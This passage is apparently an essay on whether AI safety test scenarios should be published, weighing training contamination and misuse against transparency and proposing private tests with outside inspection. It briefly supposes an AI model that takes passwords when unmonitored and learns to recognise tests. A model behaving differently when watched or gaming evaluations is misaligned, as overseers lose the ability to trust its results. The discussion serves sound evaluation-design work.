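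The case against publishing test scenarios is stronger for safety evaluations than it was for speech benchmarks. Developers can train on published scenarios, and later models exposed to them may recognise similar ones. A detailed test of hacking or weapons knowledge can also help people who want to misuse a model. Anthropic gives this risk of misuse as one reason for withholding details from its reports. It also cites commercial secrecy, which is a much weaker reason for keeping a safety result from the public.

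How much harm publishing a test does depends on what a model would learn from it. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked. A model trained on its questions would at least learn to admit that it is an AI, which is what the test is meant to encourage. But if a published test checks whether a model takes passwords when it appears to be unmonitored, training on it might only teach the model to recognise the test.

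It is better to keep tests of the second kind private but let outside examiners inspect them. The developer or examiner can still publish the scoring rules, the number of trials, the results for each condition and a few example scenarios. They can also release old scenarios once new ones are ready, provided the new ones differ in setting and style as well as wording.
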